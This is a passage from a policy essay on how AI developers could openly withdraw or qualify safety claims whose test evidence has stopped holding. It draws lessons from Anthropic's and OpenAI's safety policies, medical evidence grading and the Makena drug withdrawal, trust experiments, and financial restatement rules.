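The 2025 version of Anthropic's rule partly addresses the problem of developers who would rather not test their models. If safeguards apply whenever a developer doesn't know whether a model has reached the threshold, the developer gains nothing by skipping a test. But the developer could still declare a model far below the threshold on thin evidence, such as a survey of 16 staff, so someone else has to check that judgment.

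### Time limits, interim safeguards and outside review

A middle course is to increase the consequences the longer a claim goes unsupported. On the day it withdraws its claim about Model B, the developer could add filters and monitoring and stop offering the model to new customers. It might then have 60 days to find new evidence, or to show that its safeguards would fail for no more than one in 200 dangerous models. If an outside reviewer found that it had done neither, the developer would stop selling the model. Nuclear plant operators also work to fixed deadlines when they can't show that a safety system would work.

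Because the developer loses little by taking the first step, it has less reason to hide the problem. The deadline keeps a best guess from becoming a permanent substitute for evidence. Axios reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said of the August pause that developers need "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, and that a fixed delay doesn't guarantee this. For the same reason, sales should not resume automatically when the 60 days end.

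Parts of this system already exist. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish an update within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. It asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a risk report. But it must commission a full outside review only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate research and the report's public version omits important information. Anthropic's own leadership, board or trust judges whether the second condition applies.

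OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Reviewers with more access are more likely to discover a hidden gap, and in the calculation above, a higher chance of discovery makes stricter consequences workable.

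A graded system can fail if the developer never takes the last step. Interim safeguards may become permanent, and a company may keep extending its own deadline. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't overrule them. Freedman expects that how long and how hard the companies try will depend on market pressure and on how difficult it is to verify alignment internally. An outside body that controlled the deadline would be less exposed to that pressure, but it would find the evidence just as hard to judge.

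## Do people trust and act on an admitted gap? Evidence from medicine

If a developer says "we do not know", its readers may trust it less, or they may carry on as before. Medicine has evidence on both possibilities, since doctors and regulators have long labelled claims they can't fully support, and researchers have tested how the public responds.

### How medicine labels weak evidence

Many medical reviewers rate evidence with a system called GRADE, which has four levels of certainty. *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*, a review that uses the system, reprints the definitions, which in short are:

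| Certainty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different |

Reviewers rate certainty separately from the size of the effect. In June 2020, for example, *The Lancet* published an infographic that showed a large benefit from eye protection against COVID-19 and labelled the certainty of the evidence "low".

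*Acute and chronic effects of stretching on balance* explains the five reasons reviewers lower a rating. The studies may have design flaws, or their results may disagree for no known reason. They may be indirect, meaning that they tested different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones that matter. They may include too few people, or researchers may have published only the favourable results. Reviewers can also raise a rating, for instance if the effect is very large or grows with the dose. They would lower the rating of many AI safety tests for indirectness, because these tests use proxy tasks in place of real attacks.

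The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of clinicians that advises doctors on screening and prevention, has a separate label for services it can't assess. The panel grades a service A, B or C if it recommends offering it to all or some patients, and D if it recommends against it. The separate label, an "I statement", means that the "current evidence is insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms", according to the table of grades in *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation Evidence-Based Guideline for the Management of CRMS/CFSPID*. Doctors may still offer the service, but their patients should understand the uncertainty.

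The panel can limit an I statement to the people it knows too little about. The National Academies' *Closing Evidence Gaps in Clinical Prevention* (2022) gives the example of ultrasound screening for a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. The screening gets a C for men aged 65 to 75 who have never smoked, a D for women who have never smoked and have no family history of the condition, and an I for women aged 65 to 75 who have smoked. A published list of USPSTF I statements also sets out the research still missing. For this screening, the missing research includes studies of when surgeons should operate on women, whose arteries may rupture at a smaller size than men's.

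### What happens after an "insufficient evidence" label

An I statement often doesn't stop people from recommending a service. *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar* (2023) reminds family doctors that an I statement is not a recommendation against a service, and that other medical organisations often recommend services that have one.

In 2001, the panel found insufficient evidence for testing every newborn's hearing, though it found enough for testing babies at high risk. Universal testing still became policy in the United States. *What Contribution Did Economic Evidence Make*, a history of that policy, argues that the panel set too high a standard and wrongly dismissed a favourable study from Colorado. If so, people were right to adopt universal testing despite the panel's finding.

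In 2011, the US Institute of Medicine recommended asking all women about violence by a partner, while acknowledging that the evidence was weak. Its report still became the basis for including this screening in the Affordable Care Act, the main US health insurance law, according to *Exploring the uptake and framing of research evidence on universal screening*.

Individual doctors may not know what the latest guidance says. *Intra-articular corticosteroid injections for osteoarthritis* reports interviews with clinicians about steroid injections for painful joints. Most thought the evidence was poor, which made them less confident in the treatment. Many had not looked at the evidence or guidelines for a long time, and most assumed that colleagues or professional bodies would tell them about any change.

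These cases have no comparison group, so they can't show how many doctors an "insufficient evidence" statement influences. But they show that people can read one and still go ahead, sometimes for good reasons. A developer that wants customers to stop using a model should therefore say so in its notice.

### Makena's approval on early evidence

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth, and the claim that it worked lost its support while the drug was on sale. In 2003, researchers published a trial of its active ingredient in 463 women who had already had a premature baby. *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate* reports that 36.3% of the treated women gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on a placebo. The researchers had stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear.

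The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, approved the drug Makena in February 2011 under accelerated approval. This procedure lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early result that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. For Makena, the early result was fewer premature births, and the unconfirmed benefit was fewer deaths and serious illnesses among newborns. The approval was therefore close to a best-guess statement with an obligation to find better evidence.

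Two leading US professional bodies had already said in 2008 that doctors should offer progesterone, the type of hormone in Makena, to women with this history. The drug was now largely standard care in the United States, which complicated the second trial. Only 391 of the 1,708 women in the trial were American.

*17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)* (Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the trial, which ran from 2009 to 2018 at 93 centres in nine countries. The drug's successive owners paid for it. Researchers randomly assigned 1,130 women to weekly injections of the drug and 578 to injections of an inert oil, and neither the women nor their carers knew which they were getting. In the table, a relative risk below 1 favours the drug.

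| Outcome | Drug | Placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% | 0.95 (0.71 to 1.26) |
| Death or serious illness of the newborn | 5.6% | 5.0% | 1.12 (0.68 to 1.61) |
| Birth before 35 weeks, US women only | 15.6% | 17.6% | 0.88 (0.55 to 1.40) |

The trial did not prove that Makena was useless. Its main result is compatible with anything from a 29% reduction in early births to a 26% increase. The researchers had expected 30% of the placebo group to give birth before 35 weeks, but only 11.5% did. By a rough calculation from the trial's figures, so few early births meant that a drug that prevented 30% of them had only about a 60% chance of producing a statistically significant result, instead of the planned 98%. But such a drug should have lowered the rate to about 8%, and the rate in the Makena group was 11.0%.

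### Three and a half years between the trial and the withdrawal

The results appeared in October 2019, and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) describes the steps in between. In October 2020, the FDA's drug reviewers proposed withdrawing the drug, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA granted the request in August 2021 and held the hearing in October 2022. Witten, a senior FDA official from a different part of the agency, presided.

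On 6 April 2023, the FDA (2023) withdrew its approval of Makena and eight generic versions. Fortune (2023) reports that this was the first time the agency had formally forced off the market a drug approved on early data. Other companies had pulled such drugs voluntarily once the FDA made clear that it intended to order their removal.

Some doctors had stopped prescribing the drug long before the FDA acted. The manufacturer said at the hearing that use had fallen by 45% since the trial's publication. The Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025) points out that the trial may not account for all of the fall, because the pandemic began a few months after publication.

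Other doctors and the insurers waited. MDedge (2020), in a training article that favours the drug, reports that the two professional bodies reaffirmed it as standard care soon after an FDA advisory meeting on the trial. Five of the six practising obstetricians there had voted to keep it on sale while researchers gathered more data. Pink Sheet's *OIG Accelerated Approval Report Spotlights Financial Costs Ahead Of Congressional Debate* (2022) reports that insurers' coverage did not change after the trial failed, and researchers at Tufts Medical Center suggested the FDA might be encouraging this by leaving the drug on the market. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval Reform Target?* notes that promotion of the drug during the dispute also became an issue at the hearing.

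The delay cost Medicaid, the public insurer for Americans on low incomes, a lot of money. The Center for Evidence-based Policy estimates that Medicaid spent $362.3 million on Makena and its generics from 2019 to 2021, for at least 66,000 women. Axios' *Preterm birth drug saga reflects concerns with FDA's fast-track process* (2022) reports that the health department's Inspector General put Medicaid's spending on Makena at nearly $700 million for 2018 to 2021. Both figures include months before the trial's publication and leave out the final 15 months on sale, so neither measures the cost of the delay alone.

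Patients also took risks for a benefit that nobody could demonstrate. BioPharma Dive describes a woman who took Makena after the trial had failed, when the drug had been on the market for nine years. She blames it for lasting bladder and hormonal problems. One case can't show that the drug caused them, but she might have decided differently if the FDA had already withdrawn its approval.

### What each side argued about Makena

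Covis, which owned Makena by the time of the hearing, agreed that the new trial had not confirmed a benefit for newborns. It argued that the women in that trial were at lower risk than those in the first, and that the new result did not "cancel or invalidate" the old one. It proposed keeping Makena on sale for a narrower group of high-risk women while it ran another trial. This was like an AI developer keeping a safety claim but adding a caveat.

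The FDA's reviewers replied that they had looked for a group of women the drug helped and found none. Covis based its proposed group on 87 of the trial's 1,708 women, and called that analysis "hypothesis generating". The reviewers argued that women shouldn't take a drug with known risks, including blood clots and allergic reactions, if it had no demonstrated benefit.

Some supporters of the drug worried about fairness. Premature birth is more common among Black women in the United States, but 87% of the women in the new trial were white. A speaker for the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance argued that results from American women of colour should count for more than results from white women in Europe. The reviewers answered that the drug's effect had not differed between Black and other women in the first trial either.

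All 15 voting members of the advisory committee agreed that the new trial had not confirmed Makena's benefit. Thirteen said the available evidence did not show that the drug prevented premature births, one said it did and one abstained. The committee voted 14 to one against leaving Makena on the market during another trial.

The member who abstained did so because nobody could say that the drug was ineffective either, and several who voted no agreed with her about that. One of them, Ellenberg, said that they were "basically back to square zero", where they had been before anyone studied the drug. In the worked example, the developer likewise returns to its starting estimate of 20% when the test is saturated. The members could agree that they didn't know and still vote for withdrawal, because the law allows the FDA to withdraw an accelerated approval when the required trial fails to confirm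 the benefit, even without proof that the drug doesn't work.

Several members also thought that leaving Makena on sale would mislead doctors and patients. One of them said that people expect an approved drug to be safe and effective, whatever the FDA says elsewhere about the evidence. Covis argued that a new trial would be easier to run if the drug stayed available. But the committee's patient representative said that if Makena were on the market, she would find a way to get it rather than risk being given a placebo. Most members agreed that continued sales would make the missing evidence harder to collect.

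Witten recommended withdrawal for much the same reasons. Public Citizen's *FDA Must Promptly Withdraw Approval of Medication for Prevention of Preterm Birth* argues that the FDA should have acted soon after the 2019 results. The case for moving faster is strong, though the hearing gave Covis a chance to show that the drug helped some women.

### Numerical ranges and vague caveats

Experiments can separate the effect of an admission from everything else that happened in a case like Makena's. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

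In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Only the drop with the vague sentence was statistically significant.

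The researchers then combined the four online experiments. The table shows how much trust changed compared with giving no caveat, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Caveat | Trust in the figure | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

People who read the vague sentence also thought the figure was more uncertain than people who read the range did. The range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, so people given no numbers may have imagined a much wider one. A developer that writes "there is some uncertainty about this rating" could alarm its readers more than one that gives a range.

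But readers don't pay much attention to how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range in their second experiment, people's sense of the uncertainty hardly changed. A developer should therefore explain what its range means for a decision. The researchers also found that people overlooked single words such as "estimated" or "around", so readers would probably miss the caveat in "we estimate that the risk is very low".

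People's existing opinions made little difference to how they reacted to a caveat. In the fourth experiment, on immigration to Britain, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but a caveat affected them the same way it affected everyone else. In the BBC experiment, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. They noticed the uncertainty, but it did not significantly reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

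Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison early in the pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). They told people that about 17% of infected 70- to 80-year-olds needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points out of seven, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source, while the vague statement lowered it by 0.12 points.

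A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found much the same for forecasts of deaths as for current figures. This matters because safety claims are partly forecasts. The vague sentence again lowered trust in the figure, but this time neither kind of caveat affected trust in the source. Admitting uncertainty didn't increase trust in either study, so a developer shouldn't expect to gain trust from readers like these by being candid.

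### When the evidence itself is weak

A range says how far off a figure might be. A developer whose test is saturated has to admit something more awkward, which is that the evidence behind its claim is poor. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, tested this kind of admission with versions of *The Lancet*'s infographic on eye protection. In their second experiment, 1,191 Americans saw the evidence labelled as high quality, labelled as low quality, or not labelled. Their average answers, again out of seven, were:

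| Label | Trust in the information | How well eye protection works | Intention to wear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |
| None | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |

People who saw no label responded much like those told the evidence was good. The "low quality" label reduced trust by 0.25 standard deviations compared with no label. If readers treat AI safety claims the same way, a developer that stays silent about a saturated test lets them keep assuming its evidence is sound.

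The lower trust in the information is not necessarily bad, because people should trust a claim less when its evidence is weak. The participants also avoided the overreaction that supporters of a caveat fear a withdrawal would cause. Their rating of eye protection fell by only about a third of a point, so most did not take "low quality evidence" to mean "it doesn't work".

The effect on what people planned to do was weaker, and the differences in the table are not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment with 949 people, those who saw the "low quality" label were 0.18 standard deviations less willing to wear eye protection than those who saw "high quality". *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports that in later trials in Norway and the United States, admitting uncertainty also made people less likely to say they would wear glasses for protection.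 One version of the admission reduced trust in the information in Norway, but none clearly did so in the United States. Readers can therefore change their plans without losing much trust in the information.

### Trust after a source corrects itself

A developer that withdraws a claim is also correcting something it published, which none of these experiments tested. News organisations face a similar choice when they find a story was wrong. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed people simulated Twitter feeds in which an outlet retracted its own report, other people questioned the report, or both. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) gives the sample as 2,862 people.

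The outlet's own retraction corrected readers' beliefs more than outside criticism did, and more than the two together. It also reduced trust in the outlet, but Freitag and colleagues describe the loss as small. If the same is true of AI, criticism from an evaluator such as METR can't replace a notice from the developer. But the retracted news reports were false, and a safety claim that has lost its support may still be true, so a developer could lose less trust or more.

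How a source admits its limits may also matter. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024) found in five studies with 2,034 people that the public trusts scientists more if they seem willing to admit they could be wrong. *Trust in scientists hasn't recovered from COVID. Some humility could help* (2024) reports that when scientists pointed to limits in their methods or results, people saw them as humbler but trusted the research less. Only scientists who expressed humility about themselves avoided this loss of trust. A developer can't rely on that kind of humility, because its readers need to know what is wrong with the test.

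### How far this applies to AI developers

Most of these experiments concerned official statistics or public health advice, from sources with no product to sell. An AI company profits when people believe its safety claims, so readers may start out more suspicious. According to *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, people whose trust is already low may take an admission of uncertainty as a sign that nobody is accountable. But they are even more likely to mistrust claims of absolute safety, so a suspicious audience is a poor reason to keep an overconfident claim.

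Suspicious and trusting readers may also draw opposite lessons from a correction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports on an experiment with news stories about problems in science. People who saw the stories as typical were more likely to believe that science corrects itself if they trusted science, and less likely if they had little trust in it. A withdrawal notice could similarly reassure a developer's supporters and confirm its critics' doubts.

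Another difference is that the ranges in the experiments came from statistical calculations, while a developer's "about 20%" would be largely a judgment. We can't tell from these experiments whether a range protects trust when readers know that the company chose it. The developer should still give a number and explain how it arrived at that number.

The largest difference between medicine and AI is who decides whether a claim stands. Covis accepted that its trial had failed but still wanted to keep selling the drug, and a regulator and an independent committee had to overrule it. The FDA's acting commissioner stood aside because she had worked on the matter before. An AI developer chooses its own tests, grades its own evidence and decides whether to withdraw its own claims. It could adopt GRADE's four levels, but a rating of "moderate certainty" would mean little to outsiders unless someone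 else assigned it.

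## Are firms punished for admitting a gap? Evidence from financial reporting

A company whose shares trade in the United States has to withdraw its accounts if it finds that investors can't rely on them. Thousands of companies have corrected their accounts since the late 1990s, and share prices, lawsuits and dismissals partly show how much doing so hurt them. AI has no comparable record, so these companies offer the best test of the fear that developers who admit a gap will do worse than those who keep quiet.

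### How a company withdraws its accounts

A company that finds an error in its published accounts must first decide whether the error is material, meaning that it would affect a reasonable investor's view of the company. According to Audit Analytics' *2021 Financial Restatements* (2022), if the error is material, the company announces it in a separate notice and reissues the old accounts with corrected figures. If it isn't, the company can make a "revision", in which it corrects the old figures in its next regular report and explains the change in a footnote.

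Companies file the separate notice under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events between regular reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has required this notice since August 2004 and gives companies four business days to file it. According to SEC staff, the notice must say outright that investors can no longer rely on the accounts, and for which periods. The company should give its reasons as specifically as it can, even if it doesn't know all the facts yet. It can't disclose the news in a quarterly or annual report due that week instead, although the SEC (2017) allows that for most other events.

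An Item 4.02 notice is very close to an open withdrawal. A company can use it to tell investors to stop relying on the old figures before it has worked out the new ones. AI developers could copy this by suspending a safety rating while they investigate a broken test, instead of leaving the rating in place until they have a new estimate.

The company's auditor has a separate duty under *AS 2905*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which makes the rules for auditors of listed companies. The standard covers facts that existed when the auditor signed the audit report but came to light later. Auditors don't have to look for such facts, but when reliable information turns up, they ask whether it would have changed their report and whether anyone still relying on the accounts would care about it. If both are true, they tell the company to inform those people.

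If the company refuses, the auditor notifies every member of the board, then tells regulators and, where practical, anyone known to be using the report that they should no longer rely on it. Even if the company won't help with the investigation, the auditor can still announce that information has emerged, that the company has not helped to check it, and that nobody should rely on the report if the information is true. METR had no such power in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed its review.

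AS 2905 deals with facts that affect the accounts themselves. A companion rule, the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, is closer to the problem of lost support. It applies when auditors realise that they left out a necessary check, although nothing suggests that the accounts are wrong. Under a new version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, auditors are exempt only if it is probable that nobody is relying on their report. The PCAOB normally treats the report's presence in the company's latest filing as evidence that somebody is. By that standard, a safety claim that a developer still publishes would normally count as one that people rely on.

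Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, also requires companies to report each year on their internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors in the accounts. The most serious kind of flaw is a material weakness. *Will SPAC Restatement Wave Trigger Shareholder Litigation?* (Harwood, McBride and Simmons, 2021) quotes the official definition, under which there is "a reasonable possibility" that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material error in time. A company that reports a material weakness is admitting that its way of finding errors isn't good enough, not that its accounts are wrong. A developer makes the same kind of admission when it says that its main test is saturated.

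### Why silence can pay

A simple economic model helps explain when companies will volunteer bad news. In the model, many AI developers each have safety evidence of some quality x, spread evenly from 0 (worthless) to 1 (conclusive). A developer can publish its x or say nothing, but it can't lie. Readers trust each developer as much as they think its evidence deserves, so a developer publishes if its x is higher than the quality readers would infer from silence.

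Suppose first that every developer knows its own x, and that readers know this. If no developer published, readers would assume that each one's x was the average, 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. The rest would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too, and the average among the silent would fall to 0.125. This continues until even developers with very poor evidence have published, because readers would assume even worse of them if they stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling.

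Now suppose that only half the developers know x. The others have never checked whether their tests still work, so they have nothing to publish. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so a developer that knows its evidence is poor can stay silent and be mistaken for one that doesn't know. Let t be the quality below which an informed developer stays silent.

1. The uninformed developers are 1/2 of the total, and their average quality is 1/2.
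2. The informed developers that keep quiet are t/2 of the total, because half of all developers are informed and a fraction t of those fall below t. Their qualities run evenly from 0 to t, so their average is t/2.
3. The average quality of all silent developers is therefore (1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (1/2 + t/2), which simplifies to (1 + t²) ÷ (2 + 2t).
4. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way, so t must equal this average. Multiplying out gives 2t + 2t² = 1 + t², or t² + 2t − 1 = 0. The positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

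Out of 1,000 developers, 500 would not know the quality of their evidence, about 207 would know it and hide it, and 293 would publish it. Readers would rate the evidence of all 707 silent developers at 0.41. A developer whose evidence was worth 0.1 would get about four times the trust it deserved.

The more developers readers believe to be informed, the less room there is to hide:

| Share of developers that know x | Quality below which they keep quiet |
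|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 |

A penalty for candour, by contrast, raises the cut-off below which developers keep quiet. If publishing costs a developer 0.1 in lawsuits and lost customers, however strong or weak its evidence, the cut-off rises from 0.41 to 0.52 when half the developers are informed. Even when all of them are informed, those below 0.2 now keep quiet.

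The model predicts that the AI developers with the weakest evidence will be the least likely to disclose that it is weak. Those that volunteer an assessment of their evidence will tend to have better evidence than readers expected. The model also predicts that developers will gain from seeming not to know how good their evidence is. Requiring every developer to check regularly whether its tests still work, and to publish that it has checked, would reduce this advantage even if developers didn't have to publish the results.

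Real readers may be less suspicious than the model assumes. In the eye-protection experiment, readers treated unlabelled evidence much as if it were good, and silence is more advantageous when they do. But the model also leaves out the chance that someone discovers the problem later, which makes silence riskier.

### What happens to the share price

Researchers usually measure investors' reaction to a restatement by the abnormal return, which is the change in the company's share price minus the change in the market as a whole. *Determinants of market reactions to restatement announcements* (Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz, 2004) examines 403 restatements announced between 1995 and 1999. The average abnormal return over two days was about −9%. Prices fell further if the restatement involved fraud, affected more accounts or reduced the company's reported income.

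Share prices fell much less after later restatements. *The Changing Nature and Consequences of Public Company Financial Restatements 1997-2006* (Scholz, 2008), a study for the US Treasury, covers 6,633 restatements, with share price data for 3,310. The average two-day abnormal return was −9.5% from 1997 to 2000 and −1.3% from 2001 to 2006. The mix of errors had changed. Fraud was a factor in 29% of restatements in 1997 but only 2% in 2006, and the share involving revenue fell from 41% to 11%.

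Over the whole decade, the reaction depended heavily on what had gone wrong:

| Kind of restatement | Number with price data | Average two-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Involving fraud | 264 | −13% |
| Revenue | 814 | −6% |
| Ordinary running costs | 1,251 | −2% |
| Other costs, reclassifications and disclosures | 1,245 | −1% |
| All | 3,310 | −3% |

(The rows below the first also include fraud cases.) The median for all restatements was only about −1%, so a few very large losses pull the average down. The worst was WorldCom, which lost 93% when its fraud was announced in 2002.

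Scholz also estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Fraud lowered the return by about 10 percentage points, and a revenue error lowered it by about five. Over the full decade, the return did not clearly depend on whether the correction lowered the company's income, although it did before 2001. Investors seem to have cared less about the direction of the correction than about what the error revealed about the company's honesty and main business.

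This evidence is fairly encouraging for a developer that withdraws a safety claim because a once-good test has stopped working, since its case resembles an honest accounting error much more than a fraud. The developer would look worse if it kept the claim for a year after learning of the problem and someone then found out.

The two-day figures measure the penalty imperfectly. Scholz didn't adjust for other news companies released at the same time, which probably explains why 40% of the returns were positive. The full loss may also take longer to appear. Among companies with prices available for a year after the announcement, the further return averaged −4%. Companies that had dropped out of the data by then had larger initial falls. *Stock Price Reactions to Item 4.02 Disclosures in SEC Form 8-K Filings*, a data company's analysis of more than 8,000 notices from 2004 to 2023, also finds that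 the loss grows over time.

A more basic difficulty is that a restatement contains bad news as well as an admission. If a company reported profits it never made, its shares should fall however the truth comes out. A fair test of whether candour is punished has to compare companies that admitted a problem with companies that had a similar problem and said nothing.

### Companies that warned and companies that didn't

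*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) compared companies that had reported weak controls before having to restate their accounts with companies that had not. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of the 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010 had reported a material weakness beforehand. The other 525 had not, though 314 of them acknowledged one in hindsight when they restated.

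If the law worked as Congress intended, the companies that had failed to warn investors should have fared worse. Rice and colleagues found no sign of this on any of the four penalties they examined, and usually found the opposite:

| Penalty after the restatement | How much more likely for companies that had warned |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
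| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% |
| New auditor | 6 to 9% |

The researchers adjusted for the size of the error, how long it had lasted and how the share price reacted. The pattern held even among companies that showed evidence of deliberate misreporting. Weber said he was mildly surprised that silent companies escaped punishment, but much more surprised that candid ones were punished.

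Rice and colleagues' explanation fits the model. Executives who have reported a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it, and the report helps the SEC pick cases it can win. Executives who stayed silent can still appear not to have known. An AI developer that had warned of a saturated test would also find it hard to claim ignorance if its AI system later caused harm.

But the study includes only companies that restated their accounts. It leaves out companies that reported a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate, which are the ones that benefited most from candour. Suppose 100 companies report a weakness and 100 similar ones hide it. Reporting leads to repairs, so only 20 of the candid companies later restate, compared with 40 of the silent ones. If 50% of the candid restaters and 40% of the silent restaters are sued, a study of restatements would make candid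 companies look more likely to be sued. Yet only 10 of the original 100 candid companies are sued, compared with 16 of the 100 silent ones.

These figures are invented, and nobody can tell from Rice and colleagues' sample whether real companies followed this pattern. The companies that gave a warning may also have had worse controls in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The study does show that a company gets no leniency for an earlier warning once things have gone wrong.

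Companies seem to have behaved accordingly. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, an earlier study, Rice and Weber (2012) examined companies whose restatements stemmed from weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged the weakness while their accounts were wrong, and that share was falling. Companies that needed more outside capital were less likely to report a weakness. The leading AI developers need enormous amounts of outside capital, so this is a bad sign for voluntary withdrawals. Anthropic did declare its research threshold met while it was raising capital, but it did so in a filing that carries legal liability.

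### Corrections in the footnotes

A company can avoid an Item 4.02 notice by deciding that its error is immaterial and correcting it in a footnote. Most restatements are handled this way. According to Audit Analytics, only 21% of restatements in 2020 led a company to reissue its accounts. Many of the others were doubtless trivial, but Chung and Cohen (2019) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that companies have no clear guidelines for deciding when an error is serious enough for a notice, which has raised concerns that some use footnote corrections to hide mistakes.

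Companies could make a restatement more or less prominent in other ways. *Stealth Disclosure of Accounting Restatements* (Files, Swanson and Tse, 2009) found that some put it in the headline of a press release, usually one devoted to the error, while others used the headline for their earnings.

It is unclear whether firms protect their share price by restating their accounts quietly. *Do stealth restatements convey material information?* compares restatements announced on Form 8-K with quiet ones, which appeared only in a quarterly or annual report. Share prices fell after the announced restatements but showed no reaction to the quiet ones, either when the report came out or for up to 22 trading days afterwards. However, the quiet restatements were also less likely to affect net income, so investors may have ignored them because they didn't matter.

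*SEC regulation and the strategic disclosure of accounting restatements*, a University of Texas dissertation, found that companies with weak governance or less outside monitoring were more likely to make a restatement hard to find. Restatements disclosed without a Form 8-K were much less likely to appear in a company press release or attract press coverage. The dissertation also found some evidence that investors reacted less at first to obscure announcements and did not make up the difference later.

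CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019) reports research on companies that labelled an error immaterial although it met the usual criteria for a material one. Investors recognised that these errors mattered, but only after a delay. After adjusting for the seriousness of the errors, the researcher found that companies that corrected them quietly lost about as much as those that reissued their accounts.

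The last comparison is the most relevant to whether candid companies fare worse, because it compares serious errors with other serious errors. It suggests that investors eventually impose much the same loss however a company announces a serious mistake, so hiding one mainly delays the loss. The dissertation's result suggests the opposite, but it is more tentative and concerns obscure announcements in general.

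AI developers could probably gain more time than these companies did. A company that revises its accounts still has to print the corrected figures, and professional investors are paid to read them. A developer that quietly stops mentioning a test, or lowers a rating in a long report about newer models, gives outsiders much less to compare. Anthropic published its quiet revision of its estimate for known weapons, but its private doubt about the research threshold did not appear in print until METR's review.

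### When hundreds of companies withdraw at once

A developer might worry less about withdrawing a claim if its rivals had to do the same that week. The closest precedent involves special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs). A SPAC has no business of its own. It raises money from the public, then looks for a private company to merge with. Its investors typically get shares and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price.

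Nearly every SPAC recorded its warrants as equity, part of the owners' stake. On 12 April 2021, two senior SEC officials stated that warrants with certain common features were liabilities, or debts. The mistake was so widespread partly because two firms audited more than 90% of new SPACs in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Restatements Surge as SPACs Stumble Over Same Accounting Error* (2021). A partner at one of those firms said that every sizeable US audit firm had interpreted the rule the same way.

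By 22 June, Harwood and colleagues had counted 497 SPACs and former SPACs that had corrected their accounts, and more than 90% of them had also reported a material weakness. That autumn the SEC objected to how SPACs recorded shares that investors can return for cash, and more than 500 further corrections followed. These two errors accounted for 77% of the 1,470 restatements companies made in 2021. Restatements then fell to 458 in 2022 and 430 in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Company Accounting Error Fixes Return to Pre-SPAC Boom Levels* (2024).

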